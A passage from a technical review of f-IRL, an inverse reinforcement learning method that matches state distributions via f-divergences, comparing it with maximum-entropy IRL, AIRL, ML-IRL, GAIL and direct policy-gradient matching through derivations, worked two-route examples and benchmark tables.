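If a few extra rounds of classifier training raise D at a state from 0.99 to 0.9999, the state's weight under forward KL becomes a hundred times larger. The same change shifts the reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon values by only 4.6.

Early in training, the classifier classifies most of the learner's states correctly, so these states fall near the top of the table. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon barely distinguish a bad state from a slightly less bad one there, because their values change by only 0.01 between the first two rows. Reverse KL changes by 4.6, but this may reflect the classifier's overconfidence more than any real difference between the states.

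In its experiments, *f-IRL* limits log(D/(1 − D)) to between −10 and 10 for the adversarial baselines, which still allows D/(1 − D) to reach about 22,000. The paper does not mention a similar limit for its own classifier.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2026) divides adversarial methods into two parts, estimating the density ratio and turning it into a reward for the policy. f-IRL uses the ratio only to compute the next small update to the reward network, so one bad estimate should do less damage. *f-IRL* also extends the gradient to integral probability metrics, such as the Wasserstein distance, by replacing h_f with the negative output of a critic trained to tell the two distributions apart.

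### Adding expert trajectories to the covariance

*f-IRL* reports that the exact gradient gives little guidance on high-dimensional tasks while the learner is still far from the expert. The covariance only compares the learner's trajectories with one another, so it provides no signal towards behaviour that the learner never tries. If a learner in the two-route example takes the first route only 1% of the time, a batch of ten runs has a 90% chance of missing that route, and the estimated gradient is then zero.

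When expert trajectories are available, the program therefore computes the covariance over an equal mixture of expert and learner trajectories. In the example, 38% of the mixture takes the first route, and the expected gradient is about 24 times as large as with learner trajectories alone, whichever divergence is used. With more than two possible trajectories, the mixture can also change the gradient's direction.

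To see how, let G be the sum of reward gradients along a trajectory. The covariance over the mixture splits into three terms:

Cov_mix(H, G) = ½ Cov_learner(H, G) + ½ Cov_expert(H, G) + ¼ (H̄_E − H̄_θ)(Ḡ_E − Ḡ_θ),

where the bars are averages over expert and learner trajectories. The first term is half the original covariance. In the last, Ḡ_E − Ḡ_θ is the difference that drives ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Expert trajectories normally have a lower H, so this term raises the reward along expert trajectories and lowers it along the learner's, as the older method does.

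The locomotion experiments use 10 learner trajectories and 10 expert trajectories, the latter drawn with replacement from the demonstrations. If there is only one demonstration, all 10 expert trajectories are copies of it and the middle term is zero. With forward KL or Jensen-Shannon, the first term is also small early on, because h_f is nearly constant over the learner's states. The update is then close to a maximum-entropy update. The locomotion benchmarks therefore test a hybrid of the two methods, so they are a weaker comparison between f-IRL and its predecessor.

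*f-IRL* notes that the bias disappears when the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions match. But with only a few demonstrations, a learner that acts partly at random cannot reproduce their exact distribution, so some bias is likely to remain.

### Training the policy only partway

The theorem assumes that the policy is soft-optimal for the current reward. Training a policy to that point from scratch can take a long time. The locomotion experts, for example, trained for 1 million steps on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 3 million on the others. Repeating this after every reward update would be too slow. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes the nested loops of such methods as a significant computational burden.

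f-IRL instead starts each round of policy training from the previous round's networks and trains for only 10 episodes. It then takes two gradient steps on the reward for Reacher, or one for the locomotion tasks. It also keeps old transitions in the replay buffer, which on Reacher holds 12,000 steps, or 40 iterations of training. Old transitions remain useful because the dynamics have not changed, provided that SAC uses the current reward network to recompute their rewards.

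The drawback is that the policy lags behind the reward. Suppose the reward in the two-route example already has the right values, 0.366 at A and −0.183 at B and C, but the policy still chooses each route with probability one half. The learner spends too little time in A, so the program computes a forward KL gradient of −0.5 and raises the reward at A again. Once the policy catches up, it will visit A too often, and the reward there will have to come back down. Small reward steps limit this overshoot, but the theorem does not establish how small they need to be.

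In later work with firmer guarantees, Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026) avoid solving a full reinforcement learning problem at every update. They limit how far the policy can move each time, and show that the reward and policy can still improve steadily.

The lag also means that a good final policy does not prove that the final reward is good. The policy has trained on a long series of rewards, and earlier ones may have shaped its behaviour. A fairer test is to train an agent from scratch on the final reward alone.

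In the density experiments, the program also clamps the reward between −10 and 10. This keeps the reward from growing without limit, which can happen when no finite reward gives the best match. With α = 1, as in the Reacher experiments, the largest possible difference in reward, 20, gives odds of about 485 million to one in a single choice, so the limit rarely matters. With α = 10, the same difference gives odds of only 7.4 to one. A clamp can also stop learning, because a state whose unclamped reward is outside the range no longer contributes to the gradient.

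### Discounting and early endings

In the derivation, every trajectory has the same length T and every reward counts equally. SAC usually discounts future rewards, so a reward k steps ahead counts only γ^k as much as an immediate one. The default discount factor γ in OpenAI's *Source code for spinup.algos.pytorch.sac.sac*, a widely used implementation, is 0.99. At that value, a reward 100 steps ahead counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead counts less than 1% as much.

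The policy therefore mainly maximizes reward over the next hundred steps or so, while the covariance formula assumes that a reward at step 900 influences the choice at step 1. This difference could matter in locomotion episodes of 1,000 steps, but it matters much less on Reacher, where the last of the 30 steps would still count about 75% as much as the first.

Episodes that end early could cause larger errors. In the standard versions of Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, an episode ends when the simulated robot falls or otherwise leaves a healthy range of positions. HalfCheetah and Reacher always run to the time limit. In the first three, the reward's overall level can therefore affect whether the robot learns to stay upright, a bias that Gleave and Toyer describe.

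The reason is the critic's training target, which the documentation for DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, gives as γ(1 − done)V(s′) + r, where "done" is 1 if the episode has ended and V(s′) is the value of the next state. A fall ends the episode, so the target then includes no future value. With γ = 0.99, an extra 0.1 of reward per step raises the value of staying up relative to falling by about 10, and a penalty of 0.1 per step lowers it by the same amount.

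The constants in h_f also start to matter. Where the learner matches the expert, u is 1 and each step adds −1 to H under forward KL and +1 under reverse KL. Forward KL would therefore raise the reward of longer episodes, and reverse KL would lower it. The surrogate objective of Sikchi and colleagues omits the constant in reverse KL, which removes this effect when u is 1. The imitation library's page *Density-Based Reward Modeling* describes a related reward learner that disallows variable-length episodes by default.

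It is unclear how the f-IRL experiments handled either problem. The paper names the standard versions of the robots but gives no value for the discount factor and no rule for episodes that end early. The README for the code that Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) released also omits these details and refers to a configuration file for each experiment. The fixed-length derivation may therefore not describe the locomotion training exactly.

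### Matching a density on Reacher

The Reacher test avoids several of these complications because it has short episodes and uses no expert trajectories. Its two targets are a bell curve centred on one goal and an equal mixture of two bell curves centred on different goals. Each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.05 in both directions.

The arm cannot match either target. All the goals lie exactly on the edge of the fingertip's reach, so about 55% of each bell curve lies outside the disc, and the arm also needs time to travel to a goal. The f-IRL gradient uses only states that the learner visits, so it leaves out the unreachable part. The target therefore acts like a density that integrates to less than one, which roughly halves the forward KL gradient.

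*f-IRL* measures the match with a nearest-neighbour estimator instead of the kernel estimate that guides training. For forward KL, the estimator compares each target sample's distance to its third-nearest target sample with its distance to its third-nearest learner sample. With sets of equal size in two dimensions, a distance three times as large implies about one ninth of the density. Reverse KL swaps the two sets. Using a separate estimator makes it less likely that f-IRL will score well just by exploiting errors in the kernel estimate.

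f-IRL was more stable than the baselines, which were maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, f-MAX with reverse KL, and GAIL, an adversarial imitation method. The forward KL version of f-IRL beat the baselines on forward KL, and the Jensen-Shannon version beat them on reverse KL. The paper suggests that the baselines were unstable because they minimise the divergence only approximately. However, the curves are averages over windows of 120 evaluations, out of about 800, which would hide brief instability in any of the methods.

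The setup also put the baselines at a disadvantage. They normally learn from expert samples, but here only a density was available, so the program reweighted the learner's states by the estimated density ratio. The classifiers in GAIL and f-MAX then had to learn the same ratio again from the reweighted states, which added another source of error.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning may have had a more serious problem. Its published update subtracts the learner's average reward gradient from an average weighted by density ratios. These weights average 1 when the target is fully reachable, but about 0.5 here because so much of the target is out of reach. If the program used the formula as written, each update would also push the reward down everywhere, towards the clamp at −10. The covariance in f-IRL removes any uniform shift.

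An easier test suggests that the difference depends on the task. When the target was a bell curve at the centre of a square room, every method brought both divergences close to zero, and only maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning was slightly unstable. On Reacher, by contrast, the plotted reverse KL never fell below 2 for any method.

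## Which imitation methods leave a reward that can be reused

Of the methods in the Reacher test, f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning leave a fixed reward after training, whereas GAIL and f-MAX leave a policy and a classifier that is of little use for training another agent. The *f-IRL* paper attributes this difference to how each method connects the policy to its training signal.

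In methods that the paper calls reward-dependent, the policy is the solution for the current reward:

min_r L(r, π_r), where π_r is the soft-optimal policy for r.

A new agent that trains to convergence on the final r therefore arrives at the same policy. In policy-dependent methods, the policy π and a discriminator D (the classifier that separates expert data from the learner's) have opposing objectives:

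max_π min_D L(D, π).

The best discriminator depends on the current policy and changes whenever the policy does. GAIL, f-MAX and state marginal matching all work this way.

The table gives the signal that the policy trains on in each state of the two-route example, with α = 1. GAIL and f-MAX normally use state-action pairs, but here they use only states so that the numbers are comparable.

| Method | Coin-tossing learner: A | Coin-tossing learner: B and C | Exact match: A | Exact match: B and C |
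|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, log D | −0.511 | −1.099 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| f-MAX with reverse KL, log u − 1 | −0.595 | −1.693 | −1 | −1 |
| State marginal matching, log u | 0.405 | −0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| f-IRL and maximum-entropy, r(s) | 0 | 0 | 0.366 | −0.183 |

The first three signals are informative at first but become constant once the agent's state distribution exactly matches the expert's. The density ratio is then 1 everywhere, so the best discriminator outputs one half in every state. A new agent trained on a constant signal takes each route half the time. The learned reward instead starts at zero and ends at values that make a new agent take the first route three-quarters of the time.

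Saving the signal from earlier in training doesn't solve the problem. With the f-MAX signal for the coin-tossing learner, a new soft-optimal agent would take the first route 90% of the time. Keeping only the logarithm of the target, the part of the state marginal matching signal that doesn't depend on the policy, doesn't help either. A new agent would then prefer the first route by 36 to 1, because nothing would discourage it from visiting A too often.

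Real discriminators are never exactly optimal, so they retain some signal. *f-IRL* compared this signal with learned rewards in a square room, where the target was for the agent to spend its time evenly across the floor. The rewards from f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning rose with distance from the agent's starting corner, which draws the agent towards states that are hard to reach. The signals from the GAIL and f-MAX discriminators followed a different pattern that would not produce an even spread. This result matches the theory's prediction, but it comes from a single simple task.

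### f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Since both of these methods leave a fixed reward, the comparison between them is closer. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning minimises the forward KL between the expert's and the learner's trajectories. With a reward that depends only on the state, its update direction is

(T/α) ( E_{s∼ρ_E}[∇r(s)] − E_{s∼ρ_θ}[∇r(s)] ).

This requires only the states the expert visited, so f-IRL is not the only method that can learn without the expert's actions. For a tabular reward, the update is zero exactly when the two state marginals are equal.

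The forward KL version of f-IRL has a similar form. Let w(τ) be the average density ratio along a trajectory, (1/T) Σ_t u(s_t). The average of w over the learner's trajectories is 1, provided that the learner covers every state the expert visits. Substituting w into the covariance formula gives the f-IRL update for the reward of state x:

(1/α) ( E_θ[w(τ) η_τ(x)] − E_θ[η_τ(x)] ).

The maximum-entropy update is

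(1/α) ( E_expert[η_τ(x)] − E_θ[η_τ(x)] ).

The two methods differ only in the first term. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the expert's visits there, while f-IRL uses the learner's own visits, reweighted towards trajectories that pass through states the expert favours.

For the coin-tossing learner and the attainable target of (3/4, 1/8, 1/8), both methods make the same update, moving the rewards of A, B and C in the direction (0.5, −0.25, −0.25). The first route has w = 1.5 and the second w = 0.5, so reweighting turns the learner's even split into the expert's three-to-one split.

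In long episodes, however, the f-IRL update can be much weaker. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B at each of 1,000 steps, and the expert chooses A three quarters of the time. If the learner chooses at random, each run contains a similar mixture of A and B, so w lies between 0.97 and 1.03 in about 95% of runs and reweighting changes very little. The f-IRL update for A is 0.25/α, compared with 250/α for the maximum-entropy method. An optimiser such as Adam can rescale a small gradient, but errors in the estimated density ratio can easily exceed the differences between trajectories. This may be partly why f-IRL needed expert trajectories in the covariance for its locomotion tasks.

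The maximum-entropy method has its own problem with unattainable targets. Given the target (0.50, 0.02, 0.48), it pushes the rewards of B and C apart, even though this doesn't change the coin-tossing learner's behaviour. f-IRL leaves the two rewards equal.

The difference shows up if the dynamics change. Each maximum-entropy update is (0, −0.46, +0.46), so after 100 updates with a step size of 0.1, the rewards are 0 at A, −4.6 at B and +4.6 at C. If the second route now visits C twice, a new agent prefers it by about 9,900 to 1, although the target puts half the time in A. The forward KL version of f-IRL still has a reward of zero everywhere, so its agent splits its time evenly between A and C, which happens to be close to the target.

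When the target is attainable and the dynamics are deterministic, the two methods learn the same reward if both start from a zero tabular reward and match the target exactly. This is because their updates only change the reward in directions that can affect behaviour, and within those directions only one reward produces a given state marginal. In the two-route example, both methods end at 0.366 for A and −0.183 for B and C. Any practical advantage of either method must therefore come from other conditions, such as unattainable targets, neural-network rewards or noisy estimates.

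### What AIRL minimises

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a discriminator, as GAIL does, but is designed to leave a reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the discriminator a special form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a|s) ).

The program already knows π(a|s), the current policy's probability of the action, so it only has to learn f. The policy then trains on

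log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

Averaged over the policy's own actions, the second term is its entropy, so the policy solves a maximum-entropy problem with f as the reward.

The AIRL discriminator also outputs one half everywhere at an exact match, but f is not constant. D is one half only if exp f equals π(a|s), so f must be the logarithm of the expert's action probability. In the two-route example, f is log 0.75 for choosing the first route, log 0.25 for choosing the second, and zero afterwards, when there is nothing left to choose. A new agent with α = 1 that trains on this f favors the first route by 3 to 1, the same odds as the expert.

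Such a reward favours the actions that were best under the original dynamics, and those actions may be wrong under new dynamics. Fu and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, which splits f into a state-only reward and a separate term that absorbs the effect of the dynamics.

*f-IRL* disputes two conflicting accounts of what AIRL minimises. In the original account, Fu and colleagues argue that AIRL solves the maximum-entropy problem and so minimises the forward KL over trajectories. They show that when the policy is optimal for f, the discriminator's gradient has the same form as the maximum-likelihood gradient. Both gradients average over a mixture of expert and learner data and use importance weights to correct for sampling from the wrong distribution. *f-IRL* points out that the two sets of weights agree only if exp f, the learner's policy and the expert's policy are all equal,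 which happens only at the end of successful training.

A small calculation supports this objection. Let f be zero everywhere, which makes the coin-tossing policy soft-optimal. The maximum-likelihood gradient is +0.25 for choosing the first route and −0.25 for choosing the second. The discriminator outputs 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 for both choices, and its gradients are −0.083 and −0.25. Both methods make the first route relatively more attractive, but their gradients differ. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, reach the same conclusion and show that the gradients coincide only when the learner matches the expert perfectly.

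The other account comes from Ghasemipour and colleagues, who present AIRL as the reverse KL case of f-MAX, applied to state-action pairs. *f-IRL* objects that f-MAX uses an ordinary discriminator. With AIRL's special form, an optimal discriminator gives

f(s, a) = log( ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_θ(s, a) ) + log π(a|s).

This f depends on the current policy, so the paper argues that it cannot be a stationary reward and that AIRL does not minimise the reverse KL.

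That conclusion does not follow. Suppose the program computes f for an old policy and then trains a new policy π on it. Let J(π) be the average of f − log π over the new policy's state-action pairs. Writing each pair's probability as the probability of the state times that of the action gives

KL(new pairs ‖ expert pairs) = −J(π) + KL(new states ‖ old states).

The last term is zero when the new policy equals the old one, and for small policy changes it grows only with the square of the change. A small step that increases J therefore reduces the reverse KL. At an exact match, f stops changing and reproduces the expert. So AIRL can minimise the reverse KL and leave a fixed reward, even though f changes during training.

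Arenz and Neumann make the stronger claim that any policy with a higher J has a lower reverse KL, however large the step, but the two-route example contradicts this. If the claim were true, AIRL would not need the small policy updates that adversarial methods depend on. For the coin-tossing learner, f summed over all three time steps in which the agent acts, including the starting state, is 0.523 along the first route and −2.773 along the second. Full training on this f gives odds of 27 to 1 in favour of the first route, which increases J but also raises the reverse KL from 0.144 to 0.173. Another full round of training would reverse the odds, to 27 to 1 in favour of the second route.

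The error appears to be in the size of a penalty. The proof starts from the divergence between whole trajectories, which adds up over time steps, but the final objective includes only the average per step. With a penalty three times as large, the new policy in the example has odds of exactly 3 to 1 after one round. The published version of AIRL omits this factor, so its connection to the reverse KL holds for small policy steps, and its implementations do take small steps.

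### A likelihood method with a convergence guarantee

f-IRL alternates between brief policy training and reward updates, and its theorem does not establish that this process converges. Zeng and colleagues make this criticism, and also note that f-IRL can only learn rewards that depend on the state alone. Their own method, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (ML-IRL), chooses the reward whose soft-optimal policy gives the expert's actions the highest probability:

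max_θ E_expert[ Σ_t γ^t log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ], where π_θ is the soft-optimal policy for r_θ.

This is a bi-level problem, because evaluating the outer objective requires solving an inner problem. The outer objective contains the expert's actions, but its gradient is the expert's discounted sum of reward gradients minus the learner's. With a state-only reward, this gradient depends only on states, so the method does not need the expert's actions. The gradient is also valid under random dynamics, because the method uses the true soft-optimal policy instead of the exponential formula for trajectories.

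ML-IRL improves the policy once, then updates the reward once, so the policy can lag behind the solution for the current reward. The convergence proof bounds this lag using the error in the estimated values. With a fixed reward, each policy update multiplies that error by at most γ. Each reward update adds an error proportional to its size. If every reward update adds at most c, the total error settles at no more than c/(1 − γ), which is 100c when γ is 0.99. Small reward updates therefore keep the policy close to the solution for the current reward.

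If training runs for K iterations with a step size proportional to 1/√K, the bounds on the average error in the policy's log-probabilities and on the average squared gradient both shrink in proportion to 1/√K. For a neural-network reward, this guarantees only a small gradient, which can also occur at a poor solution. But if the reward is linear in its parameters, the likelihood is concave, so any point with zero gradient is a global optimum.

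f-IRL lacks this last property even with a tabular reward. The logarithm of a state's share of time, log ρ_θ(s), is a difference between two convex functions of the reward, so the forward KL between state marginals need not be convex.

The guarantee does not strictly cover the ML-IRL experiments either. It assumes exact evaluation of each policy and a reward whose gradient changes smoothly with its parameters. The experiments instead train SAC for 10 episodes per iteration and use a reward network with ReLU units, whose gradient can jump. The practical algorithm is therefore much like f-IRL, with a simpler reward update.

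### Results on simulated robots

*f-IRL* compares the methods on four simulated robots, using one expert trajectory. The table shows each agent's return under the true reward as a share of the expert's. The rows for the original agents average three training runs. "New agent" means an agent trained from scratch on the final learned reward.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
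| Behaviour cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-IRL, range over three divergences | 0.92–0.93 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.63–0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy, new agent | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, new agent | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are almost level on the first three robots. On Ant, all three versions of f-IRL scored higher. But with 16 expert trajectories, the maximum-entropy method reached 0.81 on Ant, within f-IRL's range of 0.73 to 0.84. The advantage of f-IRL over its closest rival is therefore limited to one robot and few demonstrations. Part of it may also come from the maximum-entropy term in f-IRL's modified update.

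The gap looks even smaller when new agents are trained from scratch on the final rewards. On Ant, a new agent trained on the maximum-entropy reward scored 0.79, while the agent trained alongside that reward had scored 0.54. New agents trained on the f-IRL rewards averaged 0.82 across the three divergences. Most of the original difference on Ant may therefore come from how well the policies adapted to their changing rewards, rather than from the quality of the final rewards.

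These results are good evidence that both methods leave a stationary reward, at least under the original dynamics. They do not show whether adversarial methods in general fail to leave one, because the only adversarial method in the retraining test was AIRL, on HalfCheetah, where the new agent scored −0.03. The retraining results also have no error bars, so small differences such as 0.88 against 0.92 on Walker2d mean little.

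AIRL's poor scores reflect this implementation more than the method. They were the same with 1, 4 and 16 expert trajectories, so a shortage of data was not the problem. Fu and colleagues had obtained far better results with a different policy optimiser and 50 demonstrations. With a state-action reward, their version scored 1,839.8 on HalfCheetah (the expert scored 1,811.2) and 1,238.6 on Ant (the expert scored 1,537.9). With a state-only reward, it scored only 891.9 on HalfCheetah, so the restriction to states may have contributed to the poor results in the later comparison.

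*f-IRL* gave every baseline a state-only discriminator or reward, which may also have hurt f-MAX, since f-MAX usually compares state-action pairs. *f-IRL* reports that the original f-MAX code was extremely sensitive to its settings. On Walker2d, f-MAX scored between 0.47 and 0.49 regardless of the number of demonstrations.

Zeng and colleagues later reran f-IRL with its published code and expert data, averaging six training runs instead of three. Their scores, again with one expert trajectory, correspond to these shares of the expert's return:

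| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| f-IRL | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| ML-IRL, state-action | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The HalfCheetah results are not comparable with the earlier ones because the expert here scored 5,098, while the expert in *f-IRL* scored 12,427. The f-IRL agent's score of 4,376 is 86% of the weaker expert's return but only 35% of the stronger one's.

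The rerun confirms that f-IRL can learn good policies from one demonstration, including on Humanoid, which the original paper did not test. It also shows no clear difference between f-IRL and the state-only version of ML-IRL. On every robot, the gap between their average scores is smaller than the standard deviation of the f-IRL runs, so the convergence guarantee did not noticeably improve imitation.

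GAIL did much worse with one demonstration but closed much of the gap with ten. Its share on Ant rose from 0.19 to 0.72, compared with 0.78 for f-IRL. The case for learning a reward is therefore weaker for someone who has plenty of demonstrations and only needs a policy.

IQ-Learn falls between the two classes. It learns only the soft Q-function, which is what SAC's critic estimates, and computes both a policy and a reward from it. It obtains the reward by subtracting the estimated value of the next state from the Q-value, so the reward depends on the dynamics and inherits any errors in the Q-function. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider it poorly suited to predicting behaviour under new dynamics.

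### Matching states without learning a reward

If nobody needs the reward, an agent can minimise the same divergence by changing its policy directly. Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient for this case. Despite the title, their method does not learn a reward. For a policy with parameters φ, the gradient is

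∇_φ L_f = (1/T) E[ Σ_t ∇_φ log π_φ(a_t|s_t) Σ_{t′≥t} h_f(u(s_{t′})) ].

Both methods use the same function h_f, and in both the gradient is 1/T times the covariance between a trajectory's sum of h_f and the gradient of its log-probability. In f-IRL, the reward determines the log-probability through the exponential formula. Here the policy determines it directly, and the dynamics drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on φ. The direct gradient is therefore exact even when the dynamics are random, unlike f-IRL's.

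In the two-route example, let φ be the log-odds of taking the first route. For the coin-tossing learner, the direct forward KL gradient with respect to φ is −0.25. Raising the reward at A by one unit raises φ by 2, so the f-IRL gradient is 2 × −0.25 = −0.5. Both methods compare the learner with the expert in the same way, but the direct method stores the result as a policy and f-IRL stores it as a reward.

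The inner sum in the formula includes only the current and later states, since an action cannot change earlier ones. This reduces noise, but long trajectories remain difficult. Agarwal, Stone and colleagues had earlier developed f-PG (2023), a policy-gradient method for reaching goals. According to Bourdrez and colleagues, f-PG compares only final states, which makes its gradient noisy over long trajectories. Their method also matches intermediate states and limits the size of each policy update.

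One application is to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The state is the partly denoised image and its noise level. At each step, a policy adjusts a denoising setting, such as how much fresh noise to add. There is no expert trajectory to copy, but adding noise to real images easily produces expert states. The usual alternative is to try many combinations of fixed settings and measure the quality of the images from each.

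Training the policy on a dataset of 64 × 64 images took about one eighteenth of the computation needed to search 512 combinations of three settings. Image quality was usually close to that of hand-tuned settings and sometimes better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the forward KL policy adjusted how strongly the image class guides generation and had an error score of 2.02, compared with 2.07 for the best constant setting and 2.38 for the reverse KL policy.

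A reward would add little here, because the same image generator will use the finished policy. But the policy is tied to its training conditions. Bourdrez and colleagues trained it on the same images as the generator, and whether it would work with a generator trained on different images is unknown.

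## What forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon each favour

When the target is attainable, all three divergences lead to the same behaviour, at least for a tabular reward and deterministic dynamics. In that setting, the trajectory distributions of soft-optimal agents form an exponential family, in which the log-probability of a trajectory is a fixed term plus the sum of its visit counts weighted by the rewards. No two members of such a family have the same average visit counts.

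To see why, suppose that two rewards, r₁ and r₂, lead to trajectory distributions p₁ and p₂ with the same state marginal. Then

log( p₁(τ) / p₂(τ) ) = (1/α) Σ_s η_τ(s) ( r₁(s) − r₂(s) ) + constant.

The right-hand side depends on the trajectory only through its visit counts, so it has the same average under p₁ and p₂. That average is KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) ≥ 0 under p₁ and −KL(p₂ ‖ p₁) ≤ 0 under p₂. Since the two are equal, both must be zero, so p₁ and p₂ are the same distribution.

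If the target is attainable, exactly one trajectory distribution matches it, and every divergence is zero at that distribution. State-only maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning also ends there, because its update is zero only when the policy's state marginal equals the target's.

In this setting, if the number of trajectories is finite, a target is attainable whenever it comes from an expert who acts under the same dynamics and takes every feasible trajectory with nonzero probability, whatever the expert's own reward. An expert who always takes the first route in the two-route example is a limiting case, since ever larger rewards bring the learner closer but no finite reward gives an exact match.

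With a tabular reward, descent also stops only at the best attainable marginal for the chosen divergence, even if the target itself is unattainable. The divergence need not be a convex function of the reward, but it is a convex function of the learner's marginal, and the attainable marginals form a convex set. Therefore, if no small change to the marginal lowers the divergence, no large change can either.

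### Different paths to the same match

The choice of divergence still affects training. Close to a match, every smooth f-divergence is approximately

(f″(1)/2) Σ_s ( ρ_E(s) − ρ_θ(s) )² / ρ_θ(s).

The factor f″(1) is 1 for forward and reverse KL and 1/2 for Jensen-Shannon, so the last stage of training is nearly the same for all three, except that the Jensen-Shannon gradient is half as large.

The gradients differ more when the learner's state distribution is far from the expert's. Suppose the expert takes the first route in three runs out of four, but the learner takes it only once in a hundred. With α = 1, the expected gradient at A is −1.48 under forward KL, −0.11 under reverse KL and −0.08 under Jensen-Shannon. The forward KL gradient is the largest in magnitude because the learner rarely visits a state that the expert often visits. If the learner instead chooses its route by tossing a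 coin, and the expert takes the first route once in 10,000 runs, the reverse KL gradient is about 4.6 times as large as the forward KL gradient, because the learner spends half its time where the expert almost never goes.

Errors in the density ratio u also affect some divergences more than others, as the classifier outputs showed. If the estimate of u is 10% too high at some state, h_f there changes by about −0.1u under forward KL, −0.1 under reverse KL and −0.1u/(1+u) under Jensen-Shannon. Jensen-Shannon is therefore the least sensitive to errors at any ratio, but it also responds least to real differences in the ratio.

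Chirra and colleagues studied how much the formula that converts the ratio into a training signal matters in adversarial imitation. They had a large language model propose and recombine formulas, trained a policy with each, and kept those that brought the policy's behaviour closest to the expert's. The formulas did not have to correspond to any divergence. The search used a single video game, but the resulting formula outperformed the standard ones for forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon on other games and on simulated robots. Adversarial imitation trains the policy directly on this signal, unlike f-IRL, but the result suggests that a formula's effect on training can matter more than the divergence it comes from.

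### When no policy can match the target

When no policy can match the target, the best policy depends on the divergence. The earlier target of 0.50 in A, 0.02 in B and 0.48 in C is an example, because B and C always get equal shares. If q is the probability of taking the second route, the learner's shares are 1 − q in A and q/2 each in B and C. The table shows the best q for each divergence, the resulting learner's score on all three divergences, and the reward that descent reaches from zero with α = 1.

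| Divergence minimised | Best q | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reward at A | Reward at B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 0.263 | 0.468 | 0.153 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.43 | 0.272 | 0.413 | 0.149 | 0.093 | −0.046 |
| Reverse KL | 0.28 | 0.368 | 0.362 | 0.169 | 0.312 | −0.156 |

Two of these solutions have simple formulas. Under forward KL, the odds of the second route against the first are

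( ρ_E(B) + ρ_E(C) ) : ρ_E(A).

Under reverse KL, they are

2 √( ρ_E(B) ρ_E(C) ) : ρ_E(A).

The learner can reach C only through B. Forward KL uses the sum of the targets for B and C, so a high target for C can make up for a low one for B. Reverse KL uses their product, so a low target for either state makes the whole route unattractive. If B's target is low, the penalty for passing through B cancels much of the benefit of reaching C.

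The gap widens as the target for B shrinks. With targets of 0.0002 for B and 0.4998 for C, the policy that minimises forward KL still takes the second route half the time, compared with 41% for Jensen-Shannon and only 4% for reverse KL. A designer who gives B a tiny target because it is dangerous would probably want the second route to be this rare, but one who cares about reaching C and just had no reason to ask for time in B would not.

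When the learner cannot match the target distribution exactly, forward KL spreads the learner over every peak, or mode, of the target, even if the learner must then spend time between them. This is usually called mode-covering. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it concentrates the learner on the peaks it can reach without spending much time in states that the target avoids.

The compromise also affects the learned reward. Reverse KL lowers the reward at C as much as at B, although the target puts nearly half the agent's time in C. Someone who infers the designer's intent from this reward would badly underestimate how much time the agent was meant to spend in C.

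Hand-written densities are one source of unattainable targets, but there are others:

- The policy may be too simple. SAC normally outputs a single bell curve over actions, which cannot represent a choice between a sharp left and a sharp right turn. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) suggests that more flexible policies, such as diffusion models, may reduce the difference between forward and reverse KL, though it expects some difference to remain.
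- The reward network may be too small or too smooth to give neighbouring states very different rewards.
- The temperature may be too high for the allowed range of rewards, which limits how strongly the agent can prefer one route.
- There may be only a few demonstrations, which an agent that acts partly at random cannot reproduce exactly.

### Whether to cover every mode

Ke and colleagues argue for reverse KL when an expert solves a task in several ways. Their example is a driver who sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right. A learner that fits a single bell curve to both options steers between them and hits the obstacle, but a learner that copies only one option avoids it.

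For example, suppose that one action sets the car's sideways position and the obstacle covers the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The expert's positions are an equal mixture of two bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the expert hits the obstacle 0.6% of the time. The bell curve that minimises forward KL has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1.02, so it hits the obstacle 38% of the time. The bell curve that minimises reverse KL closely matches one of the expert's two options and is about as safe as the expert. Ignoring the other option adds only log 2, or 0.69, to the divergence.

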